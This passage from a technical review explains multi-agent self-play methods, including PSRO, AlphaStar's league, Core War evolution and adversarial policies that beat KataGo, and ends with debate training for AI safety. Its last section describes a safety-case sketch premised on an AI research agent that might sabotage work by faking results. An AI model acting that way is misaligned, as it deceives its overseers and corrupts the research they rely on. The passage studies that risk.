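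The rule that favours hard opponents is prioritised fictitious self-play. If the learner beats opponent $j$ with probability $w_j$, it meets that opponent with probability

$$\sigma(j)=\frac{(1-w_j)^p}{\sum_k(1-w_k)^p},$$

where a larger $p$ concentrates training on the hardest opponents. With $p=2$ and win rates of 95%, 80% and 40% against three opponents, the learner plays about 1%, 10% and 89% of its games against them.

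The sampling rule also changes what the learner optimises. Against a uniform draw from 100 past opponents, a policy that always loses to one of them and beats the rest wins 99% of its games, so fixing the weakness can raise its win rate by only one percentage point. Under the prioritised rule, nearly all of its training games are against that one opponent. Vinyals and colleagues describe the prioritised rule as a smooth approximation to optimising for the worst case, whereas uniform sampling rewards the average result.

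### Three rounds of PSRO

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a method that chooses training opponents by solving a game. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues introduced it in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) as a generalisation of an older algorithm called double oracle. In each round, the developer plays the policies in the population against each other and records the average results in a payoff table. The developer then solves the table for an equilibrium, which assigns each policy a probability, and trains a new policy against opponents drawn with those probabilities. The new policy then joins the population.

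Starting from a policy that always plays rock, with exact best responses, rock-paper-scissors takes three rounds:

| Round | Population | Equilibrium of the payoff table | Best response to it | What the best response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Any action | 0 |

In round 3 no policy can win anything on average, and the procedure stops.

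In a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many deterministic policies, this procedure always ends at an equilibrium. If the best response gains nothing, no policy beats the mixture, so the mixture is unexploitable. If the best response does gain something, it must be a new policy, because the mixture already limits every policy in the population to the value of the game. The population therefore grows until the mixture is unexploitable. Lanctot and colleagues note that in the worst case, such as rock-paper-scissors, the population has to include every policy in the game.

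The amount the best response wins against the mixture is also the mixture's exploitability, so PSRO provides a measure of progress during training. Here exploitability was 1, 1 and then 0, so a developer who stopped after the second round would have gained nothing. When the best response is a trained network, the amount it wins is only a lower bound on exploitability.

Naive self-play produced the same three policies, and an equal mixture of them would have been just as good. Solving the table helps when the game is less symmetrical. Suppose rock's win over scissors counts double. Naive self-play still visits rock, paper and scissors equally often, but always playing rock beats the equal mixture by an average of a third of a point per game. Solving PSRO's last table gives the equilibrium, which plays paper with probability one half and rock and scissors with probability one quarter each.

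PSRO outputs a population with a probability for each member, and its guarantee covers only the mixture. The newest member in the example above, for instance, always plays scissors.

Estimating the payoff table takes a lot of computation. A population of 50 policies in a symmetric game has 1,225 pairs, and measuring each win rate to within about 2 percentage points takes nearly 3 million games. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these games as the method's main use of compute. With $n$ players and $K$ policies each, the table has $K^n$ entries. Lanctot and colleagues designed a parallel version that avoids the table by estimating the mixture during training, but it loses some accuracy.

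They also found that a policy trained only against the equilibrium mixture never learns to play in situations the mixture does not reach, so it may do badly against an unusual opponent. To address this, they gave every member of the population a minimum probability of being the opponent. Outside two-player zero-sum games, a policy can also overfit to one equilibrium when the game has several. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) notes that PSRO's guarantees do not carry over to such games and studies other ways of solving the table.

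### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind first deployed AlphaStar as a mixture of policies and later as single policies. In December 2018, an early version played five games each against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the agents came from the equilibrium mixture over all the agents the training run had produced. DeepMind sampled them without replacement, so a player could not prepare for the next agent by studying the last one. AlphaStar won all ten games. MaNa then won an exhibition game against a single new agent, but that agent had trained for only seven days and had a more restricted view of the map, so the loss does not show that the mixture was necessary.

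The final version entered the public online ladder later in 2019 with one network for each race, and ranked above 99.8% of active players. These three networks were the main agents in a league that also contained nine other learners trained to find weaknesses.

A main agent played 35% of its training games against current main agents and 50% against past members of the league under the prioritised rule. The remaining 15% went to past main agents that it could no longer beat and to old exploiters. If there were no such opponents, it used those games for self-play.

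Three main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents. When an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, a frozen copy of it joined the league. The exploiter then returned to its starting weights, which came from imitating human games, and began again. Six league exploiters did the same against the league as a whole, looking for strategies that none of its members could beat. Exploiters did not have to be robust themselves. This process runs the trained-exploiter test of exploitability throughout training and adds every successful exploit to the opponents that the main agents must learn to handle. Attacker-defender training of language models similarly replays old attacks in some cases.

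In the simplified setting of the earlier comparison, adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The populations as a whole also became stronger. Vinyals and colleagues measured this by having two populations play each other, each using its best mixture. The score rose from 6% without exploiters to 35% with main exploiters and 62% with both kinds.

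The league's cross-play matrix helps explain why one main agent was good enough to deploy. Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles of three players in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 3 million cycles included an exploiter, while only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. This gap is too large to be explained by the smaller number of main agents. If main agents had made up a quarter of the league, as they did of the learners, and had cycled as often as the other players, about 47,000 cycles would have involved only them.

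Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, the equilibrium mixture over the league gave most of its probability to recent players, and main exploiters became less successful over time. These results are good evidence that the last main agents were the strongest policies the run produced. They are weaker evidence that those agents were close to equilibrium, because each exploiter had limited time and started from the same imitation of human play. The ladder games also could not show how close they were, because AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts and opponents had little chance to study it and develop a counter-strategy.

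### Why some games need more mixing than others

Naive self-play produced superhuman chess and Go players, but it never settles in rock-paper-scissors. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) attribute this difference to the geometry of the games. They propose that the policies in games people enjoy form the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and a policy usually beats those well below it. Width represents the variety of policies at the same skill level that beat each other in cycles. The shape is widest at middling skill. It narrows towards perfect play, where few styles remain, and towards the bottom, because few policies lose to everything.

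Nash clustering divides a game's policies into layers. It finds the game's equilibrium, removes every policy that the equilibrium uses, and repeats with the policies that remain. For example, a game might have five policies: an expert that beats all the others, three that beat each other like rock, paper and scissors, and a novice that loses to all the others. The first cluster is the expert, the second is the three cycling policies, and the third is the novice, so the layers have widths of 1, 3 and 1.

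This example also shows why training needs several opponents of middling skill. A learner that only has to beat the rock-like player may turn into the paper-like one, which is no progress. If it has to beat all three, it can only become the expert. Czarnecki and colleagues prove more generally that a policy that beats every member of a complete cluster must belong to a higher cluster. The complete cluster contains an equilibrium mixture that no policy at its level or below can beat, so any such policy would lose to or tie with at least one member.

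"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" also proves that games with many moves contain extremely long cycles. In the construction, each policy has a number, and two policies exchange their numbers through their opening moves. A fixed table then determines which one should win, and the other loses on purpose. The table can set any pattern of wins and losses, including a single cycle that contains every policy. Tic-tac-toe allows 47 such policies. In Go, the order in which a player fills one half of the board can carry about 1,000 bits, which gives a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ policies. No sensible player would use these policies, and the theorem shows only that long cycles exist, not that they become rarer as skill increases.

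The evidence for the shape is experimental. Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 players for each of eight small board games, including Connect Four and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. They varied each player's search depth and random seed, and included players that tried to lose. For a ninth game, they used the AlphaStar league. Clusters were largest at middling skill in all nine games.

They then simulated training with populations of different sizes. At each step, they replaced the oldest member with the weakest available policy that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling through the same policies. In almost all of the games, populations above some critical size reached the strongest policies. No population was large enough in the disc game, an artificial game made entirely of cycles, while a single opponent was enough in a game where a rating determined every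 result.

If the hypothesis is right, a system that is already strong when competitive training starts needs a less elaborate rule for choosing opponents. Search or imitation of strong humans can provide that initial strength, which would explain why the latest copy is a good enough opponent in some projects. The hypothesis would also explain why deploying a single policy can work at the end of training, even if a population was necessary earlier.

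The hypothesis does not cover every game. In Blotto, where players secretly divide troops among several battlefields, the clusters keep growing with skill because any predictable division loses to some other division. Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker, shows a similar pattern. These clusters are made up of deterministic policies, and a single network that randomises its bets can replace many of them, so a developer does not always need to store many networks when the clusters are large at high skill.

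### Doubts about the spinning top

Some of the shape may come from how Czarnecki and colleagues sampled the players. In tic-tac-toe, a player that searches all nine moves ahead does not use the random moves that distinguish one seed from another, so its copies are identical. The researchers removed duplicates before the analysis, so the top would look narrow even if many different perfect policies existed. Their one piece of evidence that does not depend on sampling is that the cycle length their theorem guarantees in tic-tac-toe falls quickly when they restrict policies to deeper search. This length is only a lower bound on the longest cycle.

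"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" also cautions that the AlphaStar data describe the league more than StarCraft. The paper pictures a game as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how much strategies of similar skill beat one another in cycles. None of the league's agents tried to lose, so one would expect its top to have no narrow lower end. It has one because later agents trained to beat the earliest ones, which never trained to defend themselves against later agents.

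*Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (Omidshafiei, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) compared games by drawing a graph of which policies beat which and measuring features such as the number of three-way cycles. Most of the board games ended up close together. Czarnecki and colleagues had given the AlphaStar league the same label as these games, but here it fell into a separate group with two artificial games, in which the number of cycles a policy takes part in correlates strongly with its skill.

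Seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo formed a ranking with no cycles, but sampled policies for 3×3 Go formed a strongly cyclic graph. The comparison is not controlled, because the board sizes and the numbers of players compared differ. But AlphaGo's developers trained those agents to win, not to represent the possible ways of playing, and Omidshafiei and colleagues conclude that a matrix of results between such agents describes the training process more than the game. A ranking without cycles among the checkpoints of one training run is therefore weak evidence that the game has no cycles at that level of play.

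Tic-tac-toe alone has more than $10^{567}$ deterministic policies, and Omidshafiei and colleagues call choosing a representative sample an open problem. Their results do support the link between cycles and difficulty. Across many games, double oracle (PSRO's predecessor) took more rounds to solve those with more three-way cycles.

### Digital Red Queen

Few studies repeat competitive training often enough to show whether separate runs produce the same policies. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) ran it 96 times from different starting points in Core War, a 1984 programming game. Two or more short programs, called warriors, share the memory of a simulated computer and take turns executing one instruction each. Each is designed to crash the others, for example by overwriting their code, and the last one running wins.

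This study uses an evolutionary search rather than adjusting a network's weights. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes new warriors and modifies existing ones. The search sorts warriors by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best one of each type. This preserves variety, and performance fell when the researchers removed this sorting. After each round the best warrior becomes the champion, and the next round looks for a warrior that does well against all earlier champions. This resembles fictitious self-play, except that the old opponents all appear in the same battle. Each round produces a single program, and no step solves for a mixture.

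In a battle of $N$ warriors that lasts $T$ steps, the warriors still running at each step share $N/T$ points equally, so a warrior scores more by surviving longer and by eliminating others.

The researchers first ran only one round of search against each of 294 warriors written by humans. Warriors that the language model wrote without any search beat 1.7% of the human warriors on average. The evolved warriors together beat or tied with 283 of the 294 (96%), but individually they beat or tied with only 28% on average, because each had specialised in beating its training opponent.

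In the full experiment, the researchers ran many rounds from each of 96 human-written warriors and tested the champions against 317 human-written programs. The average share of these programs that a champion beat or tied rose over the rounds, even when each round's only opponent was the previous champion. One of the better warriors, which the researchers chose as an example, beat 80% of the programs and tied another 4%. These figures measure the breadth of a champion's performance, not its exploitability.

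Training against the previous ten champions instead of only the last one reduced the number of three-way cycles across all runs by 77%. Some cycles remained, so the champions still could not be ranked consistently from weakest to strongest.

To see whether the runs converged, Kumar and colleagues represented each champion's behaviour as a list of its scores against the human programs. These lists grew more alike across the 96 runs as training went on. They also changed less from round to round within each run, partly because adding one more opponent makes less difference when there are already many. This does not explain the convergence between runs, which the researchers had not expected.

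The convergence is weak. It appears in averages over many runs but not in every individual run. The fitted curve is logarithmic, so rounds 10 to 100 would bring only about as much change as rounds 1 to 10.

The code did not converge. The researchers turned each warrior's code into a list of numbers with an embedding model, and the spread of these lists across runs stayed about the same. The embedding does capture something relevant to performance, because a linear model could use it to predict 44% of the variation in how many human-written programs a warrior beat or tied with. All the runs used the same language model and instructions, which may have pushed them towards similar behaviour. But if the model had kept writing the same program, the code would have converged too.

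How much the training path matters therefore depends on what one wants to predict. The runs differed in their starting program and their random choices, and these differences affected the scores less as training continued. This counts against the strongest form of the path-dependence prediction, in which runs keep their separate strengths and weaknesses however long they continue. At any practical number of rounds, though, a developer could forecast the average champion's results much better than those of a particular run. Programs with similar scores can also use different methods, and the scores would not show a flaw that none of the 317 test programs triggers. Someone who has checked the code from one run would still have to check the code from the next, even if the two programs score alike.

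## How starting weights, unexplored play and stopping time shape the result

Two runs with the same game, learning rule and choice of opponents can end in different policies. The game may have several equilibria, and which one a run reaches may depend on chance. Some situations may come up so rarely in training that play there depends on the starting weights. The policy may still be changing when the developer stops the run.

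### Several equilibria in a zero-sum game

In a two-player zero-sum game, it does not matter for the guaranteed score which equilibrium a run reaches. Suppose one run ends at the equilibrium $(x,y)$, with $x$ in the first seat and $y$ in the second, and another run ends at $(x',y')$. Player 1 wants a high payoff $J$ and player 2 a low one, so

$$J(x',y)\le J(x,y)\le J(x,y')\le J(x',y')\le J(x',y).$$

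Each inequality in the chain holds because an equilibrium policy is a best response to the other policy in that equilibrium. For example, $x$ does at least as well against $y$ as $x'$ does. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all the payoffs in it are equal and both equilibria have the same value.

Player 1's policy $x$ from one run and player 2's policy $y'$ from the other also form an equilibrium. For any player 1 policy $z$, $J(z,y')\le J(x',y')=J(x,y')$, so player 1 cannot gain by switching from $x$ when player 2 plays $y'$. The same argument works for player 2.

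Equilibrium policies can still differ in how much they win from an opponent's mistakes. In the game below, player 2 pays player 1 the amount shown:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 |

Player 2 should always choose Left. Player 1 can't be exploited if it always chooses Top or always chooses Bottom, but only Bottom gains when player 2 mistakenly chooses Right. If player 2 learns to avoid Right early in training, player 1 has no further reason to prefer Bottom, and which of the two it ends up choosing may depend on its starting point.

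AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess from self-play alone, shows large differences in style between runs. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, compared four runs with different random seeds. They looked at a position from the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening in which many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. Black can attack a central pawn with a knight (3…Nf6) or challenge a bishop with a pawn (3…a6). After a million training steps, the networks gave these replies the following probabilities, before any search:

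| | 3…Nf6 | 3…a6 |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% |

McGrath and colleagues found many other such cases. Each network strongly preferred one reply, even though mixing the two would presumably have been just as good. This resembles the earlier model of two behaviours with equal rewards, where a small early lead grew until one behaviour dominated. But AlphaZero learns differently, by imitating the results of its own search, so the resemblance does not show that the cause is the same.

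McGrath and colleagues take the split as evidence that neither reply has a clear advantage. This evidence is weak, because a run could also settle on a slightly worse move and stop exploring the alternative. Playing the four networks against each other from this position would help distinguish these explanations.

### When the equilibrium decides the payoff

In games that are not zero-sum, the training path can determine how much everyone earns. Suppose two players each choose between a joint project and a safe one. The row player's payoff comes first:

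| | Joint | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Safe | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both players choosing Joint is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing Safe. Let a policy that chooses Joint with probability $p$ train against its own copy. Joint then earns $4p$ on average and Safe earns 3, so under the replicator dynamic

$$\dot p=p(1-p)(4p-3).$$

A policy that starts above $p=0.75$ moves towards Joint and ends up earning 4, while one that starts below ends up earning 3. If the players have separate policies and one starts at 0.9, they reach the better outcome only if the other starts above about 0.54.

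A new network usually gives its actions roughly equal probabilities, so every random seed would start near 0.5 and end at Safe. A policy that first imitated cooperative players could start above 0.75 and earn a third more. A developer who trained only new networks could easily conclude that the starting point does not matter, because all the runs would agree.

Policies from different equilibria are no longer interchangeable either. If a Joint player from one run meets a Safe player from another, the Joint player earns nothing. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) gives an example with trained agents. One had learned to expect that two agents would move around each other clockwise. When its partner moved counterclockwise, an equally sensible convention, they blocked each other.

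Finding such failures requires a different test from the one used in zero-sum games, where exploiters are used, because an adversary rewarded only for making the other agent fail can succeed by not doing its part. In the same study, such adversaries reduced every agent's reward to zero by collecting no coins. The study's method therefore searches for partners that cause failures while following a strategy that would be rational with some other partner.

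Some convergence proofs assume that the players have already agreed on an equilibrium. *AWESOME* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) describes a learning rule that converges to a Nash equilibrium against copies of itself in every finite repeated game. The players know the payoffs, compute an equilibrium in advance and return to it whenever the others' play keeps changing. The proof assumes that they all compute the same equilibrium, which is reasonable for copies of one program but not for agents that different developers trained separately. Even copies may end up at a different equilibrium from the one they computed, because the rule sometimes makes them try a random action and adapt from there.

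### Situations that self-play rarely visits

An equilibrium policy needs a good answer to anything an opponent might do. Self-play mostly trains a policy on what its own copy does.

Suppose player 1 can play normally, which leads to a draw, or try an odd move. Player 2 has one reply to the odd move that wins and one that loses. As player 2, the network chooses the losing reply 90% of the time, but it also wrongly predicts that the odd move is bad for player 1. In self-play, player 1 therefore never tries the move, every game is a draw, and player 2 never learns the right reply. An exploiter who always plays the odd move as player 1 earns 0.8 per game.

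The network's reply to the odd move comes from its starting weights and from what it learned in positions that look similar. Networks from different runs may therefore reply differently, and their self-play scores would not show the difference.

### How adversaries beat KataGo

The best-documented case of this kind involves KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play and chooses its moves with a search guided by its network. The number of visits measures how much it searches before each move.

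Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze KataGo and trained an adversary network to beat it, starting from random weights. The adversary searched before each move, using KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early KataGo checkpoints and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, after 0.13% as much training as KataGo. It got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

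They trained a second adversary against this patched version, and it found a much more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. The adversary won all 1,048 games when the patched KataGo played without search, and 95.7% when KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move, a level at which it is much stronger than the best humans. Against the original KataGo, the adversary won 97.3% at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million, although the 72% comes from only 50 games. Searching 10 million visits takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

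If the 97.3% win rate against KataGo holds across both colours, KataGo's exploitability at that setting was at least 0.946, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. The maximum is 1, and the threshold suggested earlier for "close to equilibrium" was 0.05.

The adversary was not a strong Go player, and human amateurs beat it. In most of the games it won, KataGo's network predicted a KataGo victory with over 99% confidence until shortly before the end, often one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without computer help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

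These results form a cycle in which KataGo beats strong humans, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary. A cross-play matrix of KataGo's checkpoints could not reveal this cycle, because none of the checkpoints plays like the adversary. The cycle also limits what one can conclude from the spinning-top hypothesis, because even if cycles are rare among the strong policies that self-play produces, a policy that is weak against everyone else can still beat one of them.

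### Attempts to fix the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way. The old adversary's win rate fell to almost zero. After Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further, it won 47% of games against a newer KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was longer training on ring positions, which they tested by attacking later versions of KataGo. The second was to alternate between training an adversary and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The third was to train a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They did this to check whether the fault lay in KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches.

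New adversaries beat all three. The table shows their win rates, including one at high search from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI:

| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
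| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from a new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from a new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stops it from recapturing. KataGo's developer, in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, suggested that the network had overgeneralised from ordinary games, where similar shapes are harmless because the rule rarely matters. The network's predictions in these positions do not change when the rule changes.

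The nine-round experiment also shows that a cross-play matrix can be misleading. The new adversary won 81% of its games at 512 visits after less than 5% as much training as the final defender, although the earlier results looked like steady progress on both sides. With at least 16 visits per move, each defender usually beat all the earlier adversaries, and adversaries usually beat earlier defenders.

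The defences did make attacks harder. The new adversary could not extend its success to 4,096 visits, whereas the original adversary had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at high search. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries also took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues suggest that more efficient ways of finding varied attacks might eventually close the remaining gaps. They also suggest PSRO or DeepNash's training method, but did not test either on Go.

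### Why KataGo's skill did not make it hard to exploit

In self-play training, a flaw matters in proportion to how often it affects a game. If a ring fight decided one self-play game in 10,000, handling it correctly could raise the win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. But an adversary can bring about the same fight in almost every game, and so can win almost all of them.

KataGo's developer gives a similar explanation. Rings are rare in self-play, and what the network learns about ordinary fights does not carry over to them well enough. Ring fights also vary in the size of the ring, the space inside it and the condition of the surrounding groups, so there are a huge number of combinations. An adversary needs only one combination that the network gets wrong and has little reason to look for others, so fixing that one leaves many more.

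Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness. If both players wrongly judge a ring to be safe, neither has a reason to attack it, and training can remain in what they call a local equilibrium. Many separately developed Go programs share the weakness. The vision transformer has it too, so it can occur without convolutional networks.

The type of network still affects how serious the weakness is. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, played two networks against the original adversary from 24 positions that already contained a ring pattern. A purely convolutional network lost 70% of these games, while one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers lost 24%. They did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, so it may be more vulnerable than this result suggests.

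Both networks had learned from a million human games rather than self-play, so self-play cannot be the only cause of the weakness. A lack of suitable examples would explain the weakness under either kind of training, since strong human players presumably also produce few such rings.

Smaller games show the difference between strong and correct play more directly, because a solver can check every move. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four with three random seeds. The programs agreed with the solver on 78.5% of moves in 60 self-play games, but every game contained at least one mistake, with the first coming at about the second move on average. The solver ranks quicker wins higher, so some of these mistakes may only have delayed a victory. In one game they traced in detail, however, the position changed repeatedly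 between won, drawn and lost.

They also trained programs on Chomp, in which players take turns removing squares from a grid and whoever takes the last, poisoned square loses. Adding the solver's answers to the training data made play on a 10×11 board perfect in all 60 self-play games, but the same method chose a wrong move in 6 of 35 randomly generated positions. One would expect this if a policy learns best the positions it usually reaches. However, the result was reversed on a 9×10 board, where the method chose correctly in all 34 random positions but made mistakes in 26 of 60 full games, so the pattern is not reliable.

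In a digital card game, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that agents closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against a trained best response. Each agent had only one exploiter run, so some of the gap may be chance, but the result agrees with the evidence from Go that head-to-head strength is a poor guide to exploitability.

### When a symmetric start leads to equilibrium

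For some learning rules, whether the players start from the same point determines whether they reach equilibrium. Paes Leme, Piliouras and Schneider (2024), in *Convergence of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in Self-Play*, studied rules with low swap regret. Ordinary regret compares a player's results with the best single action. Swap regret compares them with the best rule for replacing each action, such as "play paper whenever I played rock":

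$$R_{\mathrm{swap}}=\max_\phi\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\phi(x_t),y_t)-J(x_t,y_t)\big],$$

where $\phi$ assigns a replacement to every action. In the earlier example, two players who cycled together through rock, paper and scissors had no ordinary regret. But replacing rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock would have won every round, so their swap regret was 1 per round.

Paes Leme and colleagues proved that in almost all symmetric zero-sum games, two identical learners that have low swap regret and start from the same point play close to equilibrium in all but a vanishing share of rounds. This is a stronger result than convergence of their average play.

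Low swap regret ensures that the average joint record of play approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains from any such replacement rule. Almost all symmetric zero-sum games have only one, and it is the Nash equilibrium, where both players independently use some policy $z$. Because the learners start alike and follow the same rule, they use the same policy $x_t$ in every round. Both choose action $i$ in round $t$ with probability $x_{t,i}^2$, so the average of $x_{t,i}^2$ must approach $z_i^2$ while the average of $x_{t,i}$ approaches $z_i$. Therefore

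$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(x_{t,i}-z_i)^2\ \to\ z_i^2-2z_i^2+z_i^2=0.$$

The policy cannot keep moving far from $z$, because its average squared distance from $z$ would then stay above zero.

If the learners start from different points, the probability that both choose action $i$ is $x_{t,i}\,y_{t,i}$. The average of this product can approach $z_i^2$ even if both policies keep moving, as long as their movements are uncorrelated. When Paes Leme and colleagues simulated rock-paper-scissors, a learning rule that converged from a symmetric start did not converge from an asymmetric one. They warn that without a symmetric start, a symmetric game or low swap regret, play can become complex or even chaotic. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting point grow until they change the whole path, so a particular checkpoint would be practically impossible to predict.

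Multiplicative weights does not have low swap regret in general, which is why it cycles in rock-paper-scissors even from a symmetric start. It chooses actions by their total past payoffs, regardless of the order of the rounds, and Paes Leme and colleagues proved that no rule that ignores this order can guarantee low swap regret.

Naive self-play with one network meets the symmetric-start condition, because both players share the same weights. If the players also swap seats at random, the game becomes symmetric. But standard neural-network training does not guarantee low swap regret. "Almost all" also means that a game with randomly chosen payoffs has a single equilibrium with probability 1. The theorem may not apply to chess, where payoffs are not random, every game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, many lines of play have equal value, and there may be many equilibria.

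### Stopping time

Even where the theorem applies, it allows occasional rounds of bad play. A developer who picks a random round from a long run will probably get a policy close to equilibrium, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for the last round.

A later checkpoint can be much stronger than an earlier one and have different weaknesses. In McGrath and colleagues' chess experiments, the AlphaZero network from 32,000 training steps won all 100 games against the one from 16,000. The network from 64,000 steps won 79 games against the 32,000-step network, drew 20 and lost one.

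Wang and colleagues tested whether attacks trained against one KataGo checkpoint worked against others. An adversary that beat the newest network also did well against one from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier one. An adversary trained against the early checkpoint did poorly against both later ones. Testing one checkpoint therefore doesn't show whether a later, clearly stronger one has the same weaknesses.

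### Whether the effects of the start wash out

Some evidence suggests that enough training might erase the effects of the starting point. In three AlphaZero runs, the network's implicit value for each chess piece approached the conventional value after about 128,000 steps. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), an earlier version of the study, found that human chess concepts developed similarly in a second run. In Fehlauer and colleagues' experiments, language models trained from different seeds grew more alike with scale. The behaviour of champions in Core War also grew more alike, though their code did not.

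AlphaZero's opening choices still differed sharply after a million steps, which is evidence that training does not erase all early differences. It may remove only those that lose games. In a zero-sum game, the remaining differences would then be harmless. But differences in rarely visited positions also cause almost no losses during self-play, and an adversary can exploit them to win many games. More training of the same kind may therefore remove them very slowly, and a model that avoided exploring could keep its starting behaviour even longer.

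A direct test would train policies from several seeds at several network sizes and training lengths, then train an exploiter with a fixed training budget against each final policy. Each exploiter would also play the policies from the other seeds. If the effects of the seed fade with more training, an exploiter's win rate against its own target should move closer to its win rates against the other policies. The test should also include different kinds of starting point, such as imitation of human players, because runs that all start with nearly random play may never reach the other equilibria.

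An informal version of this comparison exists in Go. Without further training, Wang and colleagues' adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These low win rates suggest that weaknesses differ between runs, although the adversary was handicapped by still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves. Human players adapted the same ring attack and beat both programs. All three programs therefore shared the broad weakness, but the details needed to exploit it differed.

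If runs from different seeds become more alike but exploiters keep beating them, the runs have converged on a shared weakness. Only a fall in the exploiters' win rates at higher budgets would indicate that the runs are approaching equilibrium.

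## Debate training: the equilibrium guarantee and the debaters that training produces

Even Go programs that researchers had deliberately hardened lost to newly trained exploiters. Debate training uses the same kind of self-play to get truthful answers from AI systems on questions that people cannot check directly. Its guarantee holds only at an equilibrium, so for any debate run we need to know whether training reached an equilibrium of the game that the judge scores, and whether the players are honest at that equilibrium.

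### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate training in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the systems learn it through self-play.

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory. A judge with limited time can check a short proof, and problems whose solutions come with such proofs make up the class NP. Irving and colleagues showed that if both debaters play optimally, the same judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. Debate lets the judge decide these harder problems because it follows only one branch of the full tree of claims, objections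 and replies. An optimal opponent steers towards the branch where a false claim is weakest, so the judge can reject the claim without reading the rest of the tree.

In a small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. When agents competed to convince it, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

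Optimal play can require unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) therefore studied debates in which the honest side needs only limited compute. The first player's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts its answer, and the second player's is one minus that probability. A first player with a correct answer has an efficient honest strategy that succeeds with at least a fixed probability against every opponent. The paper treats this as a justification for self-play training, but the result only shows that such a strategy exists, and a learning rule may still fail to find it.

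### The argument from training to equilibrium

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. A developer would have to show that debate training reaches an approximate global equilibrium, that the agent rarely gives wrong answers at that equilibrium, that continued training during deployment keeps the error rate low, and that a few errors cannot cause serious harm.

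The argument that training reaches equilibrium has several parts, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Claim | Evidence offered |
|---|---|
| Efficient policies exist that form an approximate global equilibrium | A mathematical proof about the debate rules |
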